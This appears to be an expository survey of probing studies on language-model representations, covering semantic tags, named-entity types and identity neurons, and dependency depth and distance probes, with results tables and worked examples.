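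Mamou and colleagues almost certainly used the older data, since their 61 tags include none of the ones introduced in version 0.7. Liu and colleagues also used the older data, and they compare BERT with the earlier tagger of Bjerva and colleagues, which scored 95.15% on silver labels. Both teams probably used silver labels. If so, the semantic tags in these tests come largely from the word itself, its part of speech and its entity type, which are three of the other labels in the comparison.

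### Layers of a translation network

Before BERT existed, researchers used semantic tags to test the idea that upper layers encode meaning. In *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues (2018) trained networks to translate English into Arabic, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese, using two million sentence pairs from United Nations documents for each language pair. The *encoder*, the part of the network that reads the English sentence, had four recurrent layers. The researchers then froze the network and trained a probe with one hidden layer on the vectors from each encoder layer. The part-of-speech labels came from the Penn Treebank, and the semantic tags came from the silver data.

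The table shows the percentage of words labelled correctly, averaged over the five target languages. The first encoder reads only from left to right, and the second reads in both directions.

| Encoder | Label | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | Part of speech | 87.9 | 92.0 | 91.7 | 91.8 | 91.9 |
| Left to right | Semantic tag | 81.8 | 87.8 | 87.4 | 87.6 | 88.2 |
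| Both directions | Part of speech | 87.9 | 93.3 | 92.9 | 93.2 | 92.8 |
| Both directions | Semantic tag | 81.9 | 91.3 | 90.8 | 91.9 | 91.9 |

Belinkov and colleagues conclude that higher layers are better for meaning, while lower layers tend to be better for parts of speech. The averages differ in that direction, but only slightly. With the left-to-right encoder, accuracy on semantic tags rises by 6.0 points from layer 0 to layer 1 and by only 0.4 from layer 1 to layer 4. The second gain is statistically significant for every target language except Chinese. Part-of-speech accuracy is also higher at layer 4 than at layer 1 for two target languages, by 0.4 points for French and 0.5 for Spanish.

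Parts of speech and semantic tags differ more clearly when compared with the most-frequent-tag baseline than when compared by layer. On this data, the baseline scores 91.95% for parts of speech and 82.00% for semantic tags. The left-to-right encoder only equals the baseline on parts of speech but beats it by about six points on semantic tags.

#### Which tags gain from the higher layers

Belinkov and colleagues also compared layers 1 and 4 for each group of semantic tags. The probe on layer 4 did better on most groups, including events, comparatives, logical words and the distinction between roles and concepts. The largest gain was for words that connect parts of a text. In "three men who were jailed for murder and sabotage as they battled" the African National Congress, "as" introduces a clause. The probe on layer 4 labelled it correctly, while the probe on layer 1 gave it a tag usually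 meant for prepositions. The probe on layer 4 was also better at distinguishing an "and" that joins clauses from an "and" that joins words or short phrases, which have different tags.

These are the best examples of higher layers helping with semantic tags, but they are also grammatical distinctions. Universal Dependencies has separate parts of speech for prepositions and subordinating conjunctions, while the Penn Treebank uses the same tag for both. Part of the contrast between "semantics" and "part of speech" in this experiment may therefore come from using Penn tags.

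Modality and names didn't fit the pattern. Layer 1 was better for modality, which covers words such as "not", "must" and "can". Belinkov and colleagues suggest that the probe can memorise these words because they are few and mostly unambiguous, and that memorising is easier from a lower layer. Accuracy on names did not improve significantly at layer 4, perhaps because many were missing from the network's vocabulary.

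Annotation errors are another reason to be cautious about small gains. The paper lists twelve words on which the two layers disagree. The researchers consider the label probably wrong for one of them and clearly wrong for two more, and all three are instances of "and".

### The same comparison in language models

Liu and colleagues tested both labels on every layer of six language models. If semantic tags needed more processing than parts of speech, their best layer should be higher. It never is:

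| Model | Layers | Best layer, part of speech | Best layer, semantic tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| ELMo, deeper version | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| ELMo, self-attention version | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI's first GPT | 12 | 4 and 5 (tied) | 5 |
| BERT, smaller | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| BERT, larger | 24 | 13 and 14 (tied) | 13 |

Scores for semantic tags and parts of speech also rise similarly towards the best layer, with semantic tags slightly earlier if anything. In the smaller BERT, semantic tags reach 87% of their total gain over layer 0 by layer 2, compared with 83% for parts of speech. Changing the corpus moves the peak more than changing the label does. On the English Web Treebank, parts of speech peak at layer 8, though the score there is only 0.06 points higher than at layer 6.

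The recurrent design of the translation networks can't explain the different result, because the first two versions of ELMo are recurrent too. The training task is a more likely reason. "Herself" is translated by different Spanish words in "Sarah bought herself a book" and "Sarah herself bought a book", so a translation network can use the distinction at the top of its encoder. The upper layers of a language model instead have to predict a word. This explanation would be consistent with Voita and colleagues' argument that the training task affects where information appears.

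Belinkov and colleagues tested the effect of the task more directly by training a network of the same design to reproduce the English sentence instead of translating it. It did so almost perfectly, but accuracy on semantic tags fell from 84.5% at layer 1 to 82.1% at layer 4, about the same as the most-frequent-tag baseline. Copying a sentence requires the identity of each word but not its role in context.

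A model doesn't have to be like BERT to score well on semantic tags, either. In a follow-up paper, *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* (2019), a linear probe on all the encoder layers of an English–German translation network labelled 93.4% of words correctly. The best single layer reached 93.72% in the smaller BERT and 93.83% in the larger one.

### Meaning or a finer word class

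The results so far suggest that semantic tags behave much like a more detailed set of parts of speech. In an example from Bjerva's thesis, "We must draw attention to the distribution of this form in those dialects," the semantic tags match the Universal Dependencies tags almost one to one. The only systematic differences are that "the", "this" and "those" each have their own semantic tag instead of sharing one, and that "of" has a different tag from "to" and "in".

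Bjerva also measured the overlap on a larger scale. Knowing a word's part of speech halved the uncertainty about its semantic tag, from 3.0 to 1.5. For named entities, which he measured on a different corpus, it reduced the uncertainty only from 0.8 to 0.7. Part of the overlap for semantic tags arises because the silver labels were computed from parts of speech. The remaining half of the uncertainty includes real distinctions of meaning, but also the entity types and many distinctions that can be made from the word alone, such as that between "every" and "no".

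Training on semantic tags can improve a part-of-speech tagger. When Bjerva and colleagues trained one network on both tasks, its accuracy on Universal Dependencies parts of speech rose from 94.92% to 95.71%. *What can we learn from Semantic Tagging?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2018) reports similar benefits for part-of-speech tagging, dependency parsing and judging whether one sentence follows from another. These gains don't show that the tags add information about meaning. In later experiments on 39 languages, Bjerva found that a second task tended to help part-of-speech tagging more when its labels overlapped more with parts of speech, provided it came with additional text. The semantic tags came with 930,000 words of training text, compared with 205,000 for the parts of speech, so they may have helped partly by acting as extra part-of-speech data.

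Manifold capacity doesn't separate semantic tags from parts of speech either. Capacity for semantic tags falls by 0.06 in BERT's unmasked vectors, a net change that Mamou and colleagues attribute to context obscuring the original word while adding information about the tag. Capacity for parts of speech appears to fall by about the same amount. After the first update of fine-tuning, it was 0.0903, or 61% of its value at layer 0, so the layer 0 value must have been about 0.148. A single update can hardly have changed BERT, so capacity in the original model probably also fell by about 0.06. The small change for semantic tags is therefore not evidence that BERT preserves meaning better than grammar.

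A fairer test of meaning would use only words whose semantic tag depends on the sentence, such as "herself", "any" and "a". The word "a" normally marks existence but means "each" in "$100 a day". Mamou and colleagues ran this kind of test for parts of speech, with words such as "face" and "back", but not for semantic tags.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 that test newer models with these tags are hard to find, and recent work on meaning has used other labels. For example, *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) trains linear probes to identify relations between concepts. It averages the vectors of all input tokens, so its results describe whole sequences and can't be compared directly with results for single words.

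## Named-entity types

A named-entity label records whether a word belongs to a name, whether it is the first word of that name, and what kind of thing the name refers to. The word alone does not always show which kind. "Hershey" is a person in "Hershey died in 1945", a town in "the road to Hershey" and a company in "Hershey raised its prices". Context distinguishes these uses, but some sentences also require knowledge of the world. For example, only a reader who knows that Hershey and Mars are chocolate makers can tell that "She left Hershey for Mars" is about changing jobs.

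Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, provide some evidence of how much such knowledge helps. Sixteen systems competed at labelling names in English and German news. Six teams used lists of known names as their only outside information. For the five whose gains the paper reports, the lists cut errors on English by 1% to 22%.

### Two label schemes

Researchers still use the competition's English data, known as CoNLL-2003. It has four types, far fewer than the OntoNotes scheme behind the capacity measurements.

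| | CoNLL-2003 | OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Person, location, organisation, miscellaneous | Person, organisation, geo-political entity, other location, facility, nationality or other group, product, event, work of art, law, language |
| Values | None | Date, time, percentage, money, quantity, ordinal, cardinal |
| Possible BIO labels | 9 | 37 |

CoNLL-2003 puts "Italian" and "1000 Lakes Rally" under miscellaneous, while OntoNotes has separate types for nationalities and events. "Thursday" is a date in OntoNotes but is tagged O, meaning not an entity, in CoNLL-2003. Types with the same name can also cover different things. The definitions in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026), which come from instructions for language models, include animals and fictional characters under persons, and brands and publications under organisations.

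The original CoNLL-2003 files also use the prefixes differently. B marks only the first word of a name that directly follows another name of the same type, and I marks every other word in a name. "London" on its own is therefore I-LOC, not B-LOC, and the prefix rarely distinguishes the first word of a name from the rest.

In both versions, a word's label depends on the whole name. "England" is a place, but in "Bank of England" it is part of an organisation, and the annotators usually labelled only the longest name.

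### Scoring whole names

The English test set has 46,435 words and punctuation marks but only 5,648 names. If names average between one and two words, they make up 12% to 24% of the text. A probe that labelled everything O would find no names but still be 76% to 88% accurate.

Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder therefore used F1, which scores names instead of words. It combines *precision*, the share of predicted names that are correct, with *recall*, the share of true names that the system found. A name counts as correct only if its type and both its ends are right. Suppose a probe is given "The Bank of England raised rates on Thursday" and labels "Bank" as an organisation, "of" as O and "England" as a location. Six of its eight labels are correct, but it has predicted two wrong names and missed the real one, so its F1 is zero.

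This rule puts a linear probe at a disadvantage because the probe labels each word without access to its other labels. If it labelled 90% of the words in names correctly, and its errors were independent, it would label only 81% of two-word names and 73% of three-word names correctly. Twelve of the sixteen systems in the competition used their earlier predictions when labelling the next word, which helps keep the parts of a name consistent. Part of the gap between linear probes and full entity systems may come from this difference rather than from missing information in the vectors.

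The competition's baseline simply looked up names from the training data. It labelled only those that had a single type there, and preferred the longest match. Its precision was 71.9% and its recall 50.9%, for an F1 of 59.6. This is about six points higher than the F1 of a linear probe on BERT's layer 0, although the lookup, unlike the probe, could match whole phrases.

### The low starting point

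Scores for entity types start far lower at layer 0 than those for parts of speech or semantic tags, and they gain the most points in higher layers. Missing context and the scoring rule both contribute to the low start, and so does the tokenizer, which often splits names into pieces. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) probed two language models using lists of places and historical figures, and found that the tokenizer of one, Pythia, split 97% of the names into more than one token, with a median of three. As with split Russian words, the last token's vector at layer 0 contains only the final piece.

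Higher layers appear to combine the tokens of a name well. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) regenerated whole multi-token names from a model's internal vectors, including names not in its training data.

Splitting can explain at most part of BERT's low layer-0 score on entities, because GloVe has vectors for whole words and scores no better. Both may lack information about spelling. ELMo's layer 0 computes each vector from the word's letters, so it can encode a capital letter or a typical ending even in an unfamiliar name. In Liu and colleagues' results, it scored 64.4 on entities, almost 11 points more than BERT's layer 0, but only 3.3 points more on parts of speech and 1.7 more on semantic tags. From this higher start, ELMo's entity score rose 18.5 points by its best layer, compared with 29.2 in BERT. That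 was still more than ELMo's gains on semantic tags (9.8) or parts of speech (4.0).

### Did the vectors lack entity information?

Liu and colleagues concluded from their linear probes that current methods "do not capture much transferable information about entities", and suggested adding explicit entity representations to the models. BERT's best linear score was 82.7, which would have placed eleventh in the 2003 competition. The best earlier system scored 91.4.

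Their own experiments with stronger probes on ELMo suggest otherwise. Adding a hidden layer raised the entity score enough to close about half of the gap to that system. They also trained a much larger network on the vectors, with two recurrent layers that read the sentence in both directions. It reached 90.1, but it could learn a lot about context itself, so its score is weaker evidence about the vectors than the hidden-layer result. The linear scores show at most that a linear probe can't extract all the entity information in a vector.

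The hidden-layer result has a weakness too, because the probe may have memorised names. It had 1,024 hidden units, and Hewitt and Liang found that a probe of about this size can memorise an arbitrary part-of-speech tag for nearly every word. The lookup baseline found half of the names in the test set, so memorising names could have raised the probe's score. It can't explain the whole score, though, because the probe scored 87.2 and the lookup 59.6.

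OpenAI's first GPT did much worse than BERT, with a best score of 58.1. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be because GPT processes text only from left to right, or because its training text was lowercased, which removes the capital letters that mark English names. Later left-to-right models that keep capitals do far better with larger probes, so processing direction is unlikely to be the main cause.

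### Flat capacity in BERT

The manifold results for entities look quite different from the probe scores. In *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations*, Mamou and colleagues found that the capacity of entity types stayed about the same across layers in unmasked vectors, while it fell for words, parts of speech and semantic tags. They saw a similar trend in the other models they tested.

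The line is flat because opposing changes cancel out. The radius of the entity clouds shrank, which makes them easier to separate, but their dimension and the correlation between their centres rose, which makes them harder to separate. Mamou and colleagues attribute this balance to the vectors losing some of the link between a word and its usual entity type while gaining information about the type from the surrounding words. When the word is masked, the vectors have no such link to lose, and capacity rose as the clouds' radius and centre correlation fell.

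Capacity could also stay flat because it starts low, as may happen for the open parts of speech, since "person" and "organisation" also cover a huge variety of words. But a low start would not make the radius shrink, and in unmasked vectors the radius shrank only for entity types among the five labels. The radius is therefore better evidence for the balance than the capacity is.

Capacity also measures a different task from F1. It gives all labels equal weight, so O counts as one cloud among up to 37, even though it labels more than three quarters of the text. Up to 14 of the other clouds represent values such as dates and percentages, which often contain predictable words. Each label is assigned to a side independently at random, so half of the groupings put B-PERSON and I-PERSON on opposite sides. High capacity would therefore require BERT to separate first names from surnames, as well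 as people from places.

### Finding names and typing them

Entity tests usually combine finding a name with deciding its type. Morand, Tomeh and colleagues (2025), in *ToMMeR*, separated the two. Their detector, which has fewer than 300,000 parameters, takes vectors from one layer of a frozen model and judges whether a given stretch of text is a mention of an entity. It uses a matching score for pairs of tokens,

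$$m_{ij} = \cos(W_Q z_i,\; W_K z_j)$$

where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the tokens' vectors and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are learned projections. A high score should mean that the tokens belong to the same mention. The detector combines these scores with a linear score for the last token of the stretch and another for the token after it.

The detector was trained on about 46,000 texts in which GPT-3.5 had marked entities, without the types. Using layer 6 of Llama 3.2 1B, it found 93% of the labelled mentions in thirteen benchmarks it had not trained on. Its precision was only 23%, but the benchmarks leave out many things that could reasonably count as entities. When the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini judge a sample of the predictions and used human judgments to correct its verdicts, precision was about 90%. This figure depends on a broad definition of an entity. The human annotators agreed with GPT-4.1 mini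 87% of the time, but much of that agreement could be due to chance, since both accepted most of the predictions.

Mention detection worked nearly as well after the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B as at the best layer, and noticeably worse after the last. Finding mentions therefore takes little processing in the model, though the detector also does some of the processing by comparing tokens.

To add types, Morand and colleagues adapted the detector to each benchmark and trained a classifier on the vectors of each mention's first and last tokens. The table gives F1 for this method on five models and for two earlier systems.

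| Model or system | Trained parameters | CoNLL-2003 | OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | 7.4 million | 85.0 | 82.1 |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 7.4 million | 87.3 | 85.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.6 million | 84.8 | 80.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.7 million | 86.8 | 81.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.9 million | 85.0 | 80.0 |
| EMBER, on GPT-2 XL | 11.5 million | 85.1 | 79.3 |
| GLiNER | 209 million | 88.7 | 89.0 |

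EMBER, an earlier set of probes by Popovic and Färber, labels entities while a model generates text. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that relations between entities are harder to extract this way than the entities themselves. GLiNER is a dedicated entity recogniser.

On CoNLL-2003, RoBERTa's frozen vectors come within 1.4 points of GLiNER. This is evidence against the view that language models encode little about entities. The 8B Llama scores slightly below the 3B one on both benchmarks, so larger models are not consistently better.

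The Llama scores also show how well a classifier can identify entity types without later context. When Llama reads "Hershey raised its prices", its vector for "Hershey" can't contain anything about "raised". The classifier has to infer the type from the name and the words before it, and it reaches an F1 of 80 or more on OntoNotes. BERT and RoBERTa, which can also use the later words, score slightly higher there.

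The classifier has nearly 300 times as many trainable parameters as a linear part-of-speech probe on BERT, so these results can't show how directly the vectors encode entity type. Running the same classifier on a network with random weights, as Aduah and Meyer did with their entity probe, would help to separate the classifier's contribution from the model's.

### Which entity a name refers to

A correct type may not identify which entity a name refers to. "Georgia" is a geo-political entity whether it means the country or the American state, and "Obama" is a person whether it means Barack or Michelle. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) tested whether the vectors distinguish individual entities, using names that can refer to several entities and entities that have several names.

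All five models read from left to right, so the researchers fed in each sentence twice and took the vector from the second copy, where the model had already read the full context. They reduced the vectors to 20 dimensions and checked whether the mentions closest to an entity's average vector were the mentions of that entity. The score runs from 0 to 1.

For ambiguous names, the models scored between 0.8 and 0.9 at their best layers. Llama 2 7B's score rose from 0.38 at layer 0 to 0.87 at layer 8, where the representations of the two Georgias had separated. For entities with several names, the same model's score rose from 0.30 to 0.81. Some names remained difficult, such as "Taugrés" for the basketball team Saski Baskonia, with a score of 0.5. The F1 of linear probes for entity identity peaked at about 0.9, about a fifth of the way up the models.

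The comparison with layer 0 is more convincing than the one with random vectors, which scored almost zero. Sakata and colleagues reduced the models' vectors with linear discriminant analysis, which uses the entity labels to choose the dimensions that best separate the entity types. They generated the random vectors directly in 20 dimensions, without using the labels. Layer 0 went through the same reduction as the higher layers, so the rise from 0.38 to 0.87 is a fairer measure of what the model adds.

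These scores don't isolate an entity's identity from its type, though. Some ambiguous names, such as "Oxford" for the city and the university, change type along with the entity, so separating the two uses could reflect information about either identity or type. Separating Georgia the country from Georgia the US state requires more than the type, because both are places.

#### Single neurons for single entities

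Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for neurons tied to individual entities, mainly in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. For each of 200 well-known entities, they ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and picked the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently at the end of the name. For 99% of the entities, that neuron was in the first six of the model's 28 layers.

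Some neuron will always rank first, so the ranking alone proves little. Changing the neurons' activity gives stronger evidence. When the researchers multiplied the Obama neuron's activity by −3, a measure of how well the model recalled facts about Obama fell from 1 to 0.12, while the same measure for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a similar test.

They then replaced names in questions with "X", gave X the average vector of many entities, and activated a single neuron, the one for the original entity. On 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the real name, a correct answer was among its top five predictions 63% of the time, compared with 2% when they activated another entity's neuron. An entity's neuron usually also responded to misspellings, acronyms and names in other languages, so it detects more than a particular string of letters.

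The researchers chose the strength of activation separately for each entity, so the 63% may be too high, and the effects were weaker in the other six models they tested. Still, for well-known entities in Qwen, identity is evidently available very early. A model that has identified Obama could retrieve the fact that he is a person as it retrieves his other attributes, without first assigning him a type.

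A model cannot recall the type of a name it did not see in training, so only spelling and context can indicate it. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found sparse-autoencoder features that distinguish familiar entities from unfamiliar ones. Features in earlier layers were more specialised. The features that best made the distinction were in the middle layers and worked across all four types tested: players, songs, cities and films.

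## Dependency depth

A word's dependency depth is the number of links between it and the root of the sentence, and the same word can occur at several depths in one sentence. In "The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves", the root is "moves". The Universal Dependencies scheme attaches "mouse" to "moves", "cat" to "mouse" and "fox" to "cat". Each article and preposition attaches to the noun that follows it, so "the" occurs at depths 2, 3 and 4.

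| Word | The | mouse | by | the | cat | beside | the | fox | moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attaches to | mouse | moves | cat | cat | mouse | fox | fox | cat | (root) |
| Depth | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The three occurrences of "the" have the same part of speech, semantic tag and entity label, but their depths are 2, 3 and 4.

Depths also have an order, unlike semantic tags such as negation and possibility. A word's depth can depend on words at the far end of the sentence. After "The mouse", a reader can't tell whether "mouse" is the subject of the main verb, at depth 1, or modifies another noun, at depth 2, as in "The mouse trap broke". A left-to-right model computes its vector for "mouse" from those two words alone, so the vector can at best encode a likely depth.

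### Sorting words into depth classes

In *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations*, Mamou and colleagues treated each of 22 depths as a class and measured manifold capacity, as they did for the other labels. In masked vectors, capacity for depth fell across the layers, while capacity for the other four labels rose. The radius of the depth clouds and the correlation between their centres also fell, which should have made the clouds easier to separate, but their dimension rose. In unmasked vectors, capacity, radius and dimension for depth hardly changed, while centre correlation peaked in the middle layers.

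Mamou and colleagues don't conclude that BERT adds little information about depth, although these results seem to suggest it. They argue that a test of class separation may not suit a numerical label, and they suggest regression, which predicts a number, as future work.

The problem is that capacity depends on arbitrary two-way groupings of the classes. If BERT arranged the 22 depths in perfect order along a line, a regression could predict every depth exactly. But a single cut through the line can only separate shallower words from deeper ones, which allows 44 of the 4,194,304 possible groupings. Separating the even depths from the odd ones, for example, would require information from other directions in the space.

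The deepest classes are also very small, with only 33 examples at depths 18 to 21. Only 12 of these words are at depth 18, and every deeper word has one of them as an ancestor, so all 33 come from at most 12 sentences. Their vectors may be similar because the words share a sentence and a topic, whatever their depth. Averaging over five random draws doesn't solve this, because each draw has to use the same few words.

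Mamou and colleagues credit Hewitt and Liang, who introduced control tasks, with the idea of studying vectors by depth. Mamou and colleagues evidently meant Hewitt and Manning, whose *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (2019) had already tested whether vectors encode depth as a number.

### Depth as the length of a vector

Hewitt and Manning look for a matrix $B$ that turns a word's vector $h$ into a new vector $Bh$ whose squared length equals the word's depth:

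$$\|Bh\|^2 = (Bh)^\top (Bh) \approx \text{depth}(w)$$

The same $B$ has to work for every word in every sentence. Training minimises the average error per word in each sentence, summed over the sentences $s$ of the training data:

$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|} \sum_{i=1}^{|s|} \Big|\, \text{depth}(w_i) - \|Bh_i\|^2 \,\Big|$$

where $|s|$ is the number of words in the sentence. Here is an invented example with vectors of three numbers instead of 768, and

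$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Word | $h$ | $Bh$ | Squared length | True depth | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | (0.8, 1.0, −0.6) | (0.9, −0.6) | 1.17 | 1 | 0.17 |
| can | (1.0, 0.6, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.68 | 1 | 0.32 |
| face | (0.2, −0.2, 0.1) | (0.0, 0.1) | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| every | (2.0, 0.4, 0.7) | (1.2, 0.7) | 1.93 | 2 | 0.07 |
| storm | (1.4, 0.4, 0.5) | (0.9, 0.5) | 1.06 | 1 | 0.06 |

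The errors add up to 0.63, or about 0.13 per word. "Face" has the shortest transformed vector, so the probe correctly identifies it as the root.

Squaring the length does not change the order of the words, but Hewitt and Manning found that it gave consistently better results. They did not establish why.

Unlike an ordinary linear probe, this probe has curved boundaries between predicted depths, because it applies a linear transformation and then takes the squared length, which is not linear. A word at depth $d$ should end up at a distance of $\sqrt{d}$ from the origin. If the words at each depth point in many directions, the classes form nested shells, and no hyperplane can separate a complete shell from the points inside it. The shells also get closer together with depth, from a gap of 1 between depths 0 and 1 to about 0.15 between depths 10 and 11. Vectors could therefore encode depth well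 and still do badly on a test that uses hyperplanes.

A companion probe predicts the number of links between any two words. It uses its own matrix $B$, trained so that

$$\|B(h_i - h_j)\|^2 \approx \text{distance}(w_i, w_j)$$

To reconstruct a tree, the researchers link all the words so that the total predicted distance is as small as possible. This shows which words are linked, but not which word in each pair is the parent. The depth probe can identify the parent, because it is always one level shallower.

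### Results and baselines

Hewitt and Manning trained both probes on the Penn Treebank. They scored predicted depths by Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the words by predicted depth with their order by true depth, and averaged the correlation over sentences of 5 to 50 words.

| Vectors | Rank correlation for depth | Roots found, % | Links found, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word order only | 0.27 | 2.9 | 48.9 |
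| ELMo, layer 0 | 0.56 | 54.3 | 26.8 |
| ELMo's layer 0 plus an untrained recurrent layer | 0.75 | 64.4 | 59.8 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 0.87 | 86.5 | 77.0 |
| BERT, smaller, layer 7 | 0.87 | 88.0 | 79.8 |
| BERT, larger, layer 16 | 0.89 | 90.1 | 81.7 |

The highest possible correlation is below 1, because words often share a depth and the probe almost never gives two words the same value. In the invented example, the probe never places a deeper word above a shallower one, but the correlation is only 0.89. The limit is higher in longer sentences, reaching 0.97 for a 20-word sentence with 1, 4, 6, 5, 3 and 1 words at depths 0 to 5. BERT's scores are therefore closer to the maximum than they look.

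The word-order baseline attaches each word to the one before it. This makes the first word the root, which is rarely right. ELMo's layer 0 contains no information about context or position, but a probe on it still finds more than half of the roots, presumably because most roots are verbs.

The untrained recurrent layer mixes information from the surrounding words at random, and it is the strongest baseline. ELMo's first layer has the same capacity, so comparing the two shows the effect of training. The depth correlation rises by 0.31 from ELMo's layer 0 to its layer 1, and random mixing alone provides 0.19 of that. For finding the root, it provides only 10.1 of the 32.2 points. The root scores are thus clearer evidence that training teaches the network about sentence structure. (The comparison did not include an untrained BERT.)

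Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, tested whether the probe could be memorising trees. They used the larger BERT and a corpus of web text with Universal Dependencies trees. On new sentences, the depth probe reached a correlation of 0.856. Trained on random trees instead, it reached only 0.206, even on its training sentences. Memorisation therefore can't explain much of the result for real trees.

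### How many directions depth needs

For the smaller BERT, a full-sized $B$ has 768 rows and 768 columns, or 589,824 weights. For the distance probe only, Hewitt and Manning tried matrices with fewer rows, which restrict the probe to fewer dimensions. Tree reconstruction stopped improving beyond 64 or 128 dimensions in ELMo and both sizes of BERT.

Limisiewicz and Mareček also tested depth. They split $B$ into a rotation, which preserves lengths and angles, and a list of weights that stretch or shrink each rotated dimension. A weight of zero removes a dimension from the probe, so they could count the dimensions the probe still used. They added a penalty that pushed more weights to zero.

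| Penalty | Dimensions for depth | Correlation | Dimensions for distance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 137 | 0.858 | 189 | 0.842 |
| Weak | 26 | 0.856 | 76 | 0.835 |
| Medium | 2 | 0.832 | 21 | 0.784 |
| Strong | 1 | 0.822 | 14 | 0.746 |

A single direction in the vector space is enough for a correlation of 0.822 with depth, so much of the ordering by depth lies along one line. This arrangement suits regression but leaves little for a class-separation test to detect. Distance needs more dimensions because it has to capture the relation between every pair of words. For example, two words at depth 3 may be two links apart or six.

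Limisiewicz and Mareček also trained one rotation for several tasks at once, including predicting the position of nouns and verbs in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings in which "dog" comes under "animal". The dependency depth probe shared 48 of its 62 dimensions with the probe for dependency distance and none with the WordNet probes. Dependency depth and depth in WordNet thus appear to occupy separate parts of BERT's vector space.

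### Dependence on the annotation scheme

A word's depth depends on grammatical conventions as well as on the sentence. In "London can face every storm", Universal Dependencies makes "face" the root. An alternative scheme, Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), gives function words more prominence and makes "can" the root, which changes the depth of every word except "London". The distances between the other four words stay the same, because the link between "can" and "face" only changes direction. Hewitt and Manning mention this as an advantage of probing for distance, since the results then depend less on some debatable choices about which word is the parent.

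In *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) trained depth and distance probes under both schemes in 13 languages. They combined the two probes to produce trees with directed links and counted how many words attached to the correct parent. With multilingual BERT, the Universal Dependencies probe scored 3 percentage points higher at layer 7 and 4 points higher with a weighted average of all layers.

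The advantage of Universal Dependencies was largest in languages where SUD makes the trees much taller. The height of a tree is the depth of its deepest word, and it averages 4.20 under Universal Dependencies and 5.91 under SUD. In Japanese, which uses many function words, the height rises from 4.40 to 8.18, and the advantage was more than 10 points. In Turkish, which expresses more through word endings, the height rises only from 3.01 to 3.37, and SUD had the advantage in some layers. Across the languages, the correlation between the increase in height and the advantage of Universal Dependencies was 0.82.

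Kulmizev and colleagues conclude that the models' vectors fit Universal Dependencies better in most languages. But full parsers built on a fine-tuned BERT handled the two schemes about equally well, attaching 89.9% and 89.6% of words correctly. A stronger system can therefore get the information needed for SUD trees, and part of the difference may come from the probes' difficulty with tall trees. Either way, a depth score is specific to the annotation scheme used. Hewitt and Manning's results use a third scheme, Stanford Dependencies.

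The vectors may also encode structure that Universal Dependencies leaves out. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, trained distance probes on ordinary Universal Dependencies trees and applied them to three kinds of question:

| Embedded clause | Example |
|---|---|
| Bare | What did they watch her paint? |
| Infinitival | What did they want her to paint? |
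| Finite | What did they say she painted? |

The embedded subject ("her" or "she") is one dependency link from its verb in the bare, finite and infinitival clauses. In all 13 models (1 to 27 billion parameters), the probe's distance between the two words was shorter in the finite clause than in the bare one, and longer in the infinitival clause. The differences were about 0.1 to 0.3, on a baseline of 2 to 3. The word "to" could explain the longer distance but not the shorter one.

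Chen and Chin attribute both changes to *phases*, the units in which the grammar builds a sentence in Noam Chomsky's Minimalist Program. This explanation also has to assume that sharing a finite clause reduces the distance between the two words more than the phase boundary between them increases it. To rule out effects of the wording, they left the text unchanged and replaced the model's vector for the main verb with one from another type of question. In 8 of the 13 models, all the predicted shifts occurred. The evidence that the distances vary is therefore stronger than the evidence that phases are the reason. If Chen and Chin are right, a probe trained on Universal Dependencies gives only a lower bound on how much sentence structure the vectors encode.

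### Direction and type of link

Depth and distance do not describe a tree completely. "The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat" have the same shape, with both nouns at depth 1, so neither measure shows which animal is the subject. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) adds this information with a *polar probe*, which, like the distance probe, transforms the difference between two words' vectors. The length of the result should match the number of links between the words, and for linked words its direction should give the type of link, such as subject or object. Training pushes links of the same type to point the same way and links of different types to be at right angles. Reversing the order of the two words reverses the direction, so the probe can identify the parent without a separate depth probe.

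The researchers tested whether two links of the same type pointed in more similar directions than two links of different types. The polar probe scored 95%, the distance probe 74% and the untransformed vectors 80%, where chance is 50%. The researchers suggest that the untransformed vectors score well because words with the same part of speech lie close together. This may also explain part of the polar probe's score, since the link between a determiner and a noun, for example, is nearly always of one type.

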